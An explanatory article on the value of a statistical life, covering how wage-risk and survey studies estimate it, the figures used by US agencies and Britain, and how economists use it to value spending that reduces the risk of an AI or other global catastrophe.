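# The value of a statistical life in estimates of global AI catastrophe: which figure to use and how to adjust it

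## What is the value of a statistical life, and why apply it to an AI catastrophe?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death that together prevent one expected death. Governments use it in cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a policy's gains and losses in money so that officials can compare them. For example, a rule that makes cars safer also makes them more expensive, so an agency deciding whether to adopt it needs some idea of how much people would pay for the extra safety. In recent years, some economists and philosophers have applied the VSL to the risk that advanced artificial intelligence, through misuse or a loss of human control, kills a large part of humanity. They estimate how much a safety measure is worth by multiplying the VSL by the number of people at risk and by the amount the measure would lower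 the probability of the disaster.

Suppose that 100,000 people each face a small risk of dying in the coming year, and that some measure would cut each person's risk by 1 in 100,000. The measure would prevent one death on average, though nobody can tell whose. If each person would pay $142 for it, the group would pay $14.2 million in total, which is the value of a statistical life (VSL). Dividing willingness to pay (the most money a person would give up for a stated benefit) by the size of the risk reduction gives the same result: $142 ÷ 0.00001 = $14.2 million. This is the current American figure for transport policy, given in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025.

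*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) defines the VSL as the rate at which a person regards a change in spending money as equivalent to a small change in their own risk of death. Someone with a VSL of $14.2 million would pay about $14 to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk of death. It does not follow that the same person would pay $14.2 million to escape certain death. Most people could not raise the money, and many of those who could would presumably pay more. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, its question-and-answer page on the subject, that the VSL is not an estimate of what any individual or group would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

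The name "value of a statistical life" invites confusion. According to Banzhaf's *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* (2014), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term in a 1968 essay, where he shifted the discussion from individual lives to risks in the hope of avoiding the moral difficulty of valuing life. Banzhaf thinks this only made the difficulty worse. The EPA has since proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" because the old phrase calls to mind a mugger demanding your money or your life. Britain and Canada prefer "value of a prevented fatality", according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, but the arithmetic is the same under all three names.

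### How economists estimate it

A 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of death has no direct market price. Economists therefore infer its value from choices in which people trade money against danger without quite intending to, or they ask people what they would pay for it.

A wage-risk study estimates the VSL from the extra pay workers receive in more dangerous jobs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi set out the procedure in a 2013 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He first used a federal census of fatal work injuries to calculate death rates by industry and occupation, with 50 industries and 10 groups of occupations. He separated occupations because risk varies widely within an industry. In construction, it ran from 0.6 deaths per 100,000 among office staff to 21.6 among workers who drive or move materials. He then matched these rates to 126,225 full-time employees in a 2008 government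 survey that also recorded their pay. Finally, he used a regression to estimate how pay changes with the death rate, holding constant age, schooling, union membership and other traits. One more death per 100,000 workers went with 3.95 cents more an hour, or $79 over a working year of 2,000 hours. A group of 100,000 workers would thus collect $7.9 million in extra pay for one additional expected death. These workers accept money to bear a risk, unlike the people in the $142 example, who paid to remove one.

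The estimate varies considerably with the method and the workers studied. Viscusi's data gave $9.9 million when the regression used the logarithm of the wage, and $11.1 million when it also used an older way of calculating death rates. Other studies using the same census produced estimates, in 2012 dollars, from $4.6 million for workers aged 55 to 62 to $21.5 million for white workers. One study that compared average wages across industries and left out workers' personal traits found no significant effect.

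Even with better data, pay differences would show how much workers value safety only if workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are and have a real choice among them. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, writes sceptically of studies "claiming to find" wages that compensate for voluntarily accepted risk. Even a perfect wage-risk study covers only people of working age and mainly sudden accidents, which is a noticeable gap if the result is also to be applied to children and pensioners.

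Stated-preference studies avoid some of these problems by asking people directly what they would pay for a lower risk. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* describes the usual forms. In one, interviewers ask respondents to imagine a city of 10,000 people where a new measure would prevent one premature death a year, and to state the most they would pay for it. Alternatively, interviewers ask whether respondents would pay a given price, vary the price between groups, and estimate willingness to pay from the share who accept each price. In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between packages that differ in cost, in the size of the risk, and in the cause of death or how soon the risk arises. Surveys can include retired people, and researchers know exactly what risk reduction respondents were considering, whereas in a wage study they can only guess.

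The drawback of surveys is that respondents don't actually pay, and people are poor at thinking about tiny probabilities. Careful surveys check whether the amount people offer rises with the size of the risk reduction. A person should be willing to pay nearly three times as much to reduce their risk of death by 3 in 10,000 as by 1 in 10,000. If they offer $300 for each, the smaller reduction implies a VSL of $3 million and the larger one a VSL of $1 million, and it is unclear which is right. A survey of Kuwaiti citizens, one of the OECD's examples, included such a check and estimated a VSL of $18 million to $32 million, two to three times the values used in the United States. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to Kuwaitis' higher net incomes.

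### Some terms that go with it

*Expected deaths prevented* is the number of people at risk multiplied by the reduction in each person's probability of death. A measure that removes a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 340 million people prevents 340 expected deaths, regardless of who would have died.

The *value of a statistical life-year* (VSLY) is a money value for one year of remaining life. Analysts rarely measure it directly. They usually divide a VSL by remaining life expectancy, sometimes giving later years less weight. For example, a VSL of $14.2 million spread evenly over 40 remaining years gives a VSLY of $355,000.

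*Benefit transfer* means applying a value estimated in one population to another, with an adjustment for differences such as income. For much of the world there is no alternative. Robinson and colleagues found only 26 studies from the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years.

The size of that adjustment depends on the *income elasticity*, which is the percentage change in the VSL that goes with a one per cent change in income. A country with half the income gets half the VSL if the elasticity is 1, and about 44 per cent of it if the elasticity is 1.2.

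### Why bring the figure to AI

People who worry about human extinction have often argued that it would mean an enormous number of people who might have lived good lives never exist, and that this loss outweighs almost everything else. This view is called longtermism. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but argue that it is the wrong basis for government policy, for two reasons. First, many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, longtermism would have governments place extreme burdens on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, for example by cutting pensions or medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and no democratic government could keep that up for long.

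Their alternative starts from the fact that such a disaster would kill people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and count AI disasters among the most likely causes, along with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. An American who would pay something for a safer car presumably would also pay something for a smaller chance of dying in one of these. Agencies already use cost-benefit analysis to turn that willingness into a sum of money when they regulate roads and power stations. An analyst can therefore give future generations no weight and still find that prevention is worth a great deal, as Shulman and Thornley do. The economist Charles Jones comes to a similar conclusion by a different route in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). With lives at $10 million each, he values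 removing a 1 per cent risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head.

Jones chose 1 per cent to be modest. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said that nobody has to think the probability is 90 per cent to want to act.

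Applying the value of a statistical life to an AI catastrophe is attractive because officials already use the figure and would not have to accept a new moral premise. But the figure may not suit this purpose. According to the EPA, its regulations typically cut a person's risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year, and its estimates are for reductions of about that size or smaller.

### The basic product

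The calculation itself takes one line:

benefit of prevention = people at risk × reduction in each person's probability of death × VSL

The middle term is the fall in a person's chance of dying, which equals the fall in the chance of a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would kill everyone. If it would kill five people in nine, roughly the minimum under Shulman and Thornley's definition, each person's risk falls by five-ninths as much as the chance of a catastrophe.

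For the first term, the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) puts the U.S. population at 341.8 million on 1 July 2025. The United Nations projects a world population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, as reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for the same month, just over 1 per cent lower. The round figures of 340 million and 8.3 billion are close enough for all the calculations that follow.

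A measure that lowers the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 prevents 34,000 expected deaths in the United States, a benefit of about $483 billion at $14.2 million each. Worldwide it prevents 830,000 expected deaths, a benefit of about $11.8 trillion at the same VSL. An air-quality rule that prevents 34,000 expected deaths will in practice prevent roughly that number, whereas the extinction measure has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of preventing none and a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody. The calculated U.S. benefit is the same for both, because each person's own risk falls by 1 in 10,000 either way.

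That line depends on four choices, each of which can change the answer substantially. One is the base value, the VSL before any adjustment. Robinson and colleagues put the central figures for 2015 at $9 million to $10 million for American agencies and about $4 million for the OECD, so the choice of institution alone can more than halve the result.

The $11.8 trillion above applies the American VSL to everyone on Earth. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* instead estimates VSLs for the member states of the World Health Organization by extrapolating from national incomes. Its global average for 2024 is 3.76 million international dollars (an international dollar buys in any country what a dollar buys in the United States). With that average, the same 830,000 expected deaths come to about $3.1 trillion.

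The next choice is how to account for age. Under a single VSL, a five-year-old and an eighty-five-year-old count equally, whereas under a constant value per life-year the child counts many times more. For an event that kills people of every age, the analyst has to choose one of these approaches or something in between.

The last choice, whether to assume that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk reduction, is easy to miss because the analyst makes it simply by multiplying. Under that assumption, a payment of $142 for a cut of 1 in 100,000 becomes $142,000 for a cut of 1 in 100 and $14.2 million for avoiding certain death. People's budgets can't cover payments that grow at this rate. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a study of COVID-19 policy, adjusted the VSL for this reason when the changes in annual risk it modelled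 came close to 1 in 100. Extinction adds a complication that does not arise in pandemic models. As Robinson and colleagues point out, what people will pay for safety also reflects a trade-off between spending money while alive and leaving it to others at death, and if everyone dies at once there is nobody to leave it to.

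## Which official figures are in use, and where do they come from?

The United States has several official base values. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The Environmental Protection Agency gives $10.7 million in 2022 dollars in its economic guidelines and $7.4 million in 2006 dollars on its website. These figures are closer than they look, because they are in different years' dollars and only the Department of Transportation's allows for income growth. The two agencies base their figures on entirely different studies.

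### Transportation's nine wage-risk studies

In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life saved at the earnings the victim would have lost. Many people thought this too low, since people value their parents and children for more than their pay, and agencies gradually moved to willingness to pay. By 2008 the Transportation Department had a base value of $5.8 million, mostly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. It then lost confidence in the data on workplace deaths in those studies and asked five economists for advice, including Viscusi and Alan Krupnick of the research institute Resources for the Future. The panel unanimously told the department to rely only on wage-risk studies from the previous ten years that used the federal census of fatal work injuries and sound statistical methods.

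The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) identifies 15 studies that used the census and excludes six. Two gave no overall estimate, one covered only professional drivers, and one measured risk by occupation alone. The other two produced estimates the department considered implausibly high, $21.7 million and $36.2 million in 2012 dollars. Estimates from the remaining nine ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.14 million, which the department rounded to $9.1 million.

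With the two high estimates included, the average would have been about $12.7 million and the current figure would be nearly $20 million. Dropping them is defensible, and Viscusi acknowledged that the estimates in his own excluded study were very high. But the department dropped nothing for being implausibly low, so its base value depends partly on what officials already thought a VSL should be. The nine studies it kept are also not fully independent, since Viscusi is an author of six. Their estimates also vary with how they measure danger. Studies that use death rates by both industry and occupation, of which there are six, average $8.3 million, while the three that use industry alone average $10.9 million.

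The department brings the figure up to date with a formula:

VSL in the new year = VSL in the old year × (new prices ÷ old prices) × (new real income ÷ old real income)^ε

Here ε is the income elasticity, which the department sets at 1. The department measures prices with the consumer price index and income with the median weekly earnings of American workers, adjusted for inflation. It uses the median because a few very high salaries would raise the mean. From 2012 to 2015, prices rose by 3.23 per cent and real earnings by 1.79 per cent, so the calculation was $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179 = $9.6 million. The same procedure gives $14.2 million for 2025, a rise of 56 per cent since 2012. Consumer prices account for about 40 percentage points of that rise, and real earnings, which grew by about 11 per cent, account for most of the rest.

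The department chose an elasticity of 1 as a compromise until better evidence appeared. It had previously used 0.55, from a review by Viscusi and the economist Joseph Aldy. Newer research suggested 1.44 overall, with 2.24 for low earners and 1.23 for high earners, and another study put it at 1.5 to 1.6. These estimates mostly come from comparing richer and poorer workers at the same time, and the department doubted that such comparisons show how the VSL changes as a whole population grows richer. The choice has made little difference so far. An elasticity of 0.55 would put the 2025 figure at about $13.6 million, and 1.44 would put it at about $14.9 million.

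Analysts must also repeat their calculations with a low and a high VSL, which were $5.4 million and $13.4 million in 2015 dollars. The range comes from one of the nine studies and contains the estimates of the other eight. The department warns analysts not to attach a probability to the range, since there is no reliable way to calculate how likely the true value is to lie outside it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which is part of the department, gives a later range in its handbook, *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*. That range runs from $7.9 million to $18.5 million around a central value of $13.2 million for 2023. Scaled to 2025 dollars in the same proportions, it is about $8.5 million to $19.9 million. The formula in the handbook gives the elasticity as .055, which conflicts with the department's 1.0 and is presumably a misprint of the old 0.55.

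### The EPA's older pool

The EPA's figure comes from its 1997 report to Congress on the benefits and costs of the Clean Air Act. For that report, the agency collected 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wages and five from surveys. The estimates, which the EPA (2024) still lists in its guidelines for economic analysis, run from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars and include workers in Australia and Japan as well as the United States. The agency fits them with a Weibull distribution, which cannot go below zero and can have a long tail of high values. It uses the distribution's mean, $10.7 million, and the standard deviation is $7.2 million. Four estimates above $20 million pull the mean above the median of the 26, which is about $8.6 million.

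The original mean was $4.8 million in 1990 dollars. The website's $7.4 million and the guidelines' $10.7 million are the same number adjusted for inflation to 2006 and 2022, with nothing added for income growth. On its *Mortality Risk Valuation* page, the EPA tells analysts to update the $7.4 million to the year of their analysis. Most of the gap between that figure and Transportation's $14.2 million is due to inflation, so it doesn't show that the EPA values safety half as much.

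The EPA calls these studies dated, and writes that they may reflect obsolete preferences and that the wage-risk studies among them may contain considerable measurement error. Between 2004 and 2008 its air office used a lower VSL from newer meta-analyses, $6.6 million in 2006 dollars instead of the official $7.4 million. But the agency never submitted this value to its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, and it eventually went back to the old one, reasoning that a single reviewed estimate, applied consistently, was better than a newer estimate that nobody had reviewed. The board reviewed a proposed new approach in 2011, but more than a decade later the EPA was still preparing the revised guidance.

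The EPA treats income growth as a separate adjustment. Its guidelines let analysts raise the value of deaths prevented in future years using income elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0, and some of its analyses have drawn at random from a distribution built on these three values. In a white paper, the EPA (2016) applied an elasticity of 0.4 to income growth since 1990 and got a VSL of $9.7 million in 2013 dollars. Adjusting for inflation alone would have given about $8.6 million. "The EPA's VSL" for a given year can therefore mean the figure with or without income growth, which can differ by more than 10%, so an author should say which one it is.

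In 2025 dollars, the version adjusted only for inflation is about $11.8 million. The other version starts from the 2013 figure of $9.7 million and adjusts it for inflation since then and for growth in real earnings, using an elasticity of 0.4 and the earnings growth implied by the Department of Transportation's figures. This gives about $14.0 million, almost exactly what Transportation uses.

Nearly all of the apparent gap between the two agencies' figures thus comes from the dollar year and the income adjustment. The 26 estimates from before 1992 and the nine from this century lead to nearly the same value. This is only mildly reassuring, because either average would have moved a lot if officials had chosen slightly different studies.

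### Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security

The 2016 guidelines of the Department of Health and Human Services, which regulates food and medicines, set a central VSL of $9.3 million in 2014 dollars. This is the midpoint of a range from $4.4 million to $14.2 million that Robinson and Hammitt derived from recent wage-risk and stated-preference studies. If these values grow at the same rate as Transportation's figure, the central value comes to about $14 million in 2025 dollars, with a range from about $6.6 million to about $21 million. That range extends somewhat further than Transportation's at both ends.

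Homeland Security has no estimate of its own and uses Transportation's. In *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*, a memorandum to the department's economists, Houser and Sunstein (2024) recommended $13.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2023. The department had already been using $12.5 million for 2022. They also reminded the economists that a dollar figure alone does not determine whether a regulation is justified. Some laws require or forbid a measure whatever the figures show, and some benefits have no price.

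### The EPA's decision of January 2026

In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and the fine particles known as PM2.5. The change is important, but narrower than setting the value of a life at zero, which is what many newspaper readers were told the agency had done. The EPA made the announcement in an economic analysis of new emission limits for gas turbines (EPA, 2026), which *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) dates to 12 January. The agency said it would keep estimating emissions in tons until it was confident enough in its models to put a money value on their effects again, and that it would seek peer review for any new methods.

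The agency gave uncertainty as its reason. It wrote that publishing single figures had led the public to think it understood the effects of these pollutants better than it did. Its list of uncertainties includes the valuation of deaths, but most of its argument concerns steps that come before the VSL. It questions whether pollution does measurable harm at concentrations below the national air quality standards. It also questions the shortcut of multiplying each ton of emissions by a national average benefit. A ton released upwind of a large city probably kills more people than a ton released in a desert, and the average does not reflect this difference.

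Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report for Resources for the Future, answered the agency point by point. They argue that uncertainty has always been part of these analyses. For decades the EPA has published ranges and sensitivity tests beside its central estimates, and the software it uses routinely calculates a distribution for both the number of deaths and their value. Outside scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed and supported these methods. Hubbell and Krupnick also point out that an air quality standard is a policy judgement about an adequate margin of safety, and that the evidence supports harm at concentrations below it. They defend the VSL as long used and heavily scrutinized, citing hundreds of published studies and a 2025 OECD review covering 49 countries.

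Hubbell and Krupnick are not neutral, since Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the software and Krupnick sat on the panel that shaped Transportation's figure. But their best argument doesn't depend on their authority. Costs are uncertain too, and the EPA did not stop pricing them. The turbine analysis gives industry's net savings to three significant digits, as $33.8 million to $87.0 million over eight years at a 3 per cent discount rate. The range comes from an assumption about whether companies will build two or four turbines of a certain kind. If false precision is the problem, it is hard to see why the EPA should stop pricing only the benefits. The complaint about averages per ton is reasonable, but it calls for better modelling or a wider range, because leaving out the number has the same effect on a total as entering zero.

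The EPA disputes that reading. According to Newsday, its spokeswoman told reporters that declining to price a health effect is not the same as declining to consider or value it. In the same article, Viscusi said the agency had used a value of zero for expected lives saved, which he called unprecedented, and warned that the policy would undermine the rationale for health and safety regulation in general. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's advisory, gives a more moderate assessment. Under most programmes of the Clean Air Act, the EPA may not set limits by weighing costs against the money value of health. It produces the analyses because presidents have ordered them since the 1970s, and no court will strike down a rule for lacking one. The money values mainly affect how an administration chooses among rules and defends them in public. But preventing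 deaths from the two pollutants has supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades.

The decision did not set a new VSL or withdraw the old one. On 26 January, two weeks after the turbine analysis, the EPA updated its *Mortality Risk Valuation* page and still recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars for every analysis that puts a value on lower risks of death. The Department of Transportation raised its own figure from $13.7 million to $14.2 million in March. An estimate of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe can still cite either agency's figure, but it is likely to face the EPA's objection, because the probability of catastrophe is far less certain than the number of deaths from soot. Hubbell and Krupnick's reply for soot, to publish the whole range along with the central figure, also works here.

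### Which Circular A-4 is in force

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to carry out these analyses in Circular A-4, issued in September 2003. The Biden administration replaced it with a longer version in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version with all its appendices and reinstate the 2003 text. Cordes (2026), an economist who reviewed the draft of the 2023 version for OMB, confirms that it is no longer in force. The 2003 circular is therefore the one to cite, though some older agency documents, including Houser and Sunstein's memorandum, refer to the 2023 version.

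The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains that OMB's 2003 circular noted that academic studies had found VSLs from $1 million to $10 million. OMB recommended no particular value, so each agency has been able to develop its own. In 2025 dollars, the range is roughly $1.8 million to $18 million, which includes every American figure mentioned so far except the top of the sensitivity ranges. OMB also advises against varying the VSL by age, but suggests that agencies consider reporting results per life-year as well.

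OMB gives more definite instructions on uncertainty, asking agencies to report the full probability distribution of benefits and costs where they can, with upper and lower bounds around the central estimate. Hubbell and Krupnick rely on this passage in their argument against the EPA. They expect the administration to propose major changes to the circular, so anyone who cites it in an argument about AI should check its current status.

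### The British figure

Britain's official value of a prevented fatality, which the Department for Transport maintains and other ministries also use, is roughly £2 million. At market exchange rates that is less than $3 million, about a fifth of the American figure. Lower incomes explain part of the difference. British output per head is roughly two-thirds of American, so adjusting the American figure with an income elasticity of 1 would give a British VSL of about $9.5 million.

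Most of the remaining gap comes from method. The British value rests on survey research from the late 1990s, not on an average of wage-risk studies. The surveys asked people what they would pay for safer roads or what risks they would accept to avoid an injury. The department has since raised the value in line with output per head, and it includes some medical costs and lost output, which the American figures do not add. If American agencies calculated their VSL the British way, the estimated benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe could be several times smaller, even with the same assumptions about AI.

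### What to check before adopting a figure

The dollar year is the first thing to check, because mistakes there are easy to make and easy to avoid. The Department of Transportation's 2012 value of $9.1 million still appears in papers and reports. An analyst who multiplies it by today's population and compares the result with a safety programme's cost in 2025 dollars understates the benefit by 36 per cent.

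The year of the catastrophe also matters, because the VSL is supposed to rise with income. This makes little difference for a road that will open in 2030, but it may matter more for AI, which some economists expect to raise incomes substantially before any catastrophe occurs. If real incomes doubled first, the VSL would double with the Department of Transportation's income elasticity of 1, but rise by 32 per cent with the EPA's middle value of 0.4 and by only 6 per cent with its lowest value of 0.08. The choice of elasticity, which makes little difference over a decade of ordinary growth, would then matter more than the choice between the agencies' base figures. An analyst who adjusts for future income should also check that the base value does not already include the same growth.

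The range deserves as much attention as the central figure. At Transportation's central value, a 1-in-10,000 cut in the probability of extinction is worth about $483 billion to the United States. At its low and high values, the same cut is worth $289 billion and $677 billion. Even that range may be too narrow. *Value of Statistical Life*, a meta-analysis of seven earlier meta-analyses, gives a central estimate of $8.0 million with a 90 per cent interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. The top of that interval is nearly six times the bottom, whereas Transportation's high value is less than two and a half times its low one. Readers need to know if a conclusion about AI policy holds at $14 million but fails at $5 million.

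Transportation's figure comes entirely from wage-risk studies, and the EPA's comes mostly from them. The EPA lists eight characteristics of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary or involuntary, ordinary or catastrophic, old or new, and controllable or not. The workplace accidents in wage-risk studies are usually voluntary, ordinary, old and controllable risks, while an AI catastrophe would be the opposite in nearly every respect. People might pay extra to avoid such a catastrophe, but according to the EPA, researchers do not agree on the direction or the size of such effects. The EPA's Science Advisory Board found enough evidence for only two adjustments, one for future growth in incomes and one for discounting risks that arise later. In the board's view, any other adjustment belongs in a sensitivity test, and that would include a premium for dread of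 AI.

Similar figures from different agencies may come from a single estimate. Homeland Security and the Federal Aviation Administration both take theirs from Transportation, so a paper that cites all three in support of $13.2 million is relying on one estimate. Health and Human Services derived its figure separately, but it drew on some of the same literature, and Robinson, who helped derive the figure, also sat on Transportation's panel.

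## What have analysts calculated for AI catastrophe with these figures?

The two main calculations, one by Shulman and Thornley and the other by Jones, both imply that the United States should spend far more on preventing catastrophe than it does. They use similar VSLs, $7 million and $10 million, but their assumptions about how much each dollar spent reduces the risk differ much more.

### Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion

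Shulman and Thornley, in their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), begin by listing measures the US government could take over ten years. Most are meant to address pandemics, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, and a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" that would monitor waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The measures against nuclear war include taking land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert. For AI, the government would fund research on getting powerful systems to do what people intend, and on the norms and institutions needed to govern them.

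They add up the costs to $319.6 billion and allow $400 billion to be safe. The Biden administration's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years for biological defence, which they double to cover the decade. The observatory costs another $122.4 billion, and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention costs $80 million a year. They allow up to $10 billion each for the nuclear and AI measures, so AI makes up about 3 per cent of the $319.6 billion.

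They assume that the whole list would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. If everyone is equally exposed, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
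3. At $7 million each, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. Their $7 million value of a statistical life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Their 7 per cent discount rate is the highest that American regulators were told to use. It halves the benefit because they assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole reduction in risk at the end. The measures still pass the cost-benefit test, with benefits 1.6 times their cost. They also pass, narrowly, when the calculation counts years of life instead of lives.

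Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. Combined with the department's central VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 per cent, this estimate gives a benefit of $8.05 trillion, which is more than 20 times the cost and about twelve times the benefit in the cautious calculation. The larger cut in risk contributes a factor of 5, the higher VSL a factor of 1.7 and the lower discount rate a factor of 1.5.

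The benefit is proportional to both the VSL and the risk reduction. The table shows how the ratio of benefits to costs changes with each, with the 7 per cent rate and the $400 billion cost held fixed. The lowest VSL is roughly the British figure, and the highest is the Department of Transportation's current one.

| VSL | Chance of catastrophe falls by 0.01 points | By 0.1 points | By 0.5 points |
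|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 0.07 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| $7 million | 0.16 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| $14.2 million | 0.33 | 3.3 | 16.4 |

With a reduction of 0.1 points, the measures break even at a VSL of about $4.3 million, which is below every American agency's figure and above the British one. With a reduction of only 0.01 points, none of the three VSLs is high enough.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours in 2025 that differ in the respects we are uncertain about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This thought experiment makes the claim easier to grasp, but it isn't evidence for it.

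The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a total of 17 per cent, or about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. The cautious case assumes that spending $400 billion removes about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems plausible. The less cautious case assumes that it removes more than a quarter, which is a much bolder claim.

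The calculation also doesn't show how much of the 0.1 points comes from the AI measures. By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the combined risk, yet it receives 3 per cent of the money. Nearly all the rest goes to pandemic defence, which Shulman and Thornley also justify without relying on the risk of a global catastrophe. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

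For AI policy, considering the $10 billion separately is more useful. With the same cautious VSL and discount rate, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who doubts that the whole list would lower that chance by 1 in 1,000 might still accept that the $10 billion would achieve this smaller reduction.

### Jones's share of national income

Jones asks what share of its income a society should give up to reduce the existential risk from AI. His first benchmark is Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) while limiting a disease that killed roughly 0.3 per cent of the population. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't rely on this comparison, because nobody has shown that 4 per cent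 was the right amount to lose.

He turns instead to the VSL, and to the $100,000 that an American would pay to remove a 1 per cent risk of death. Spread over the ten or twenty years before the risk arrives, that is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. But this is the price of removing the whole risk, and the money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which a person divides income between consumption and safety. The best division is the one at which another dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar consumed. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

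s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is the VSL divided by a year's consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption. Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, both of which he regards as low, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per cent of GDP.

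Effectiveness presumably changes as spending rises, so the full model specifies a curve:

risk after spending x = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes it. Jones's baseline has a risk of 1 per cent, half of it removable. He sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. The danger arrives after ten years, and he lowers the value of life to about 120 years of consumption because people will be older by then and he discounts the future.

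In this model the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The best share is 8.3 per cent with a VSL of $5 million and 20.2 per cent with $15 million. Halving the initial risk to 0.5 per cent also gives 8.3 per cent, because the result depends only on the product of the risk and the VSL. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share falls to 5.9 per cent. It also falls, to 12.5 per cent, if safety spending is much more effective than in the baseline, because society can then buy most of the available safety for less.

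Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range: a risk of 0 to 2 per cent, a removable share of 0 to 100 per cent, a VSL of $5 million to $15 million, and so on. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the proportion of runs with zero spending fell to 13 per cent. The proportions of runs depend on the ranges Jones picked, so they are not estimates of how likely it is that spending is worthwhile.

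### A problem with the 15.8 per cent

The baseline result, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, is hard to reconcile with the VSL it starts from. By Jones's own reckoning, removing all the removable risk is worth about 60 per cent of one year's GDP (half of 1 per cent, times 120 years of consumption). Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that risk, which is worth about 30 per cent of a year's GDP, so the cost is about three times the benefit. The baseline spending adds up to 158 per cent of a year's GDP, which is more than Jones's own rough estimate of what people would pay to remove the entire 1 per cent risk.

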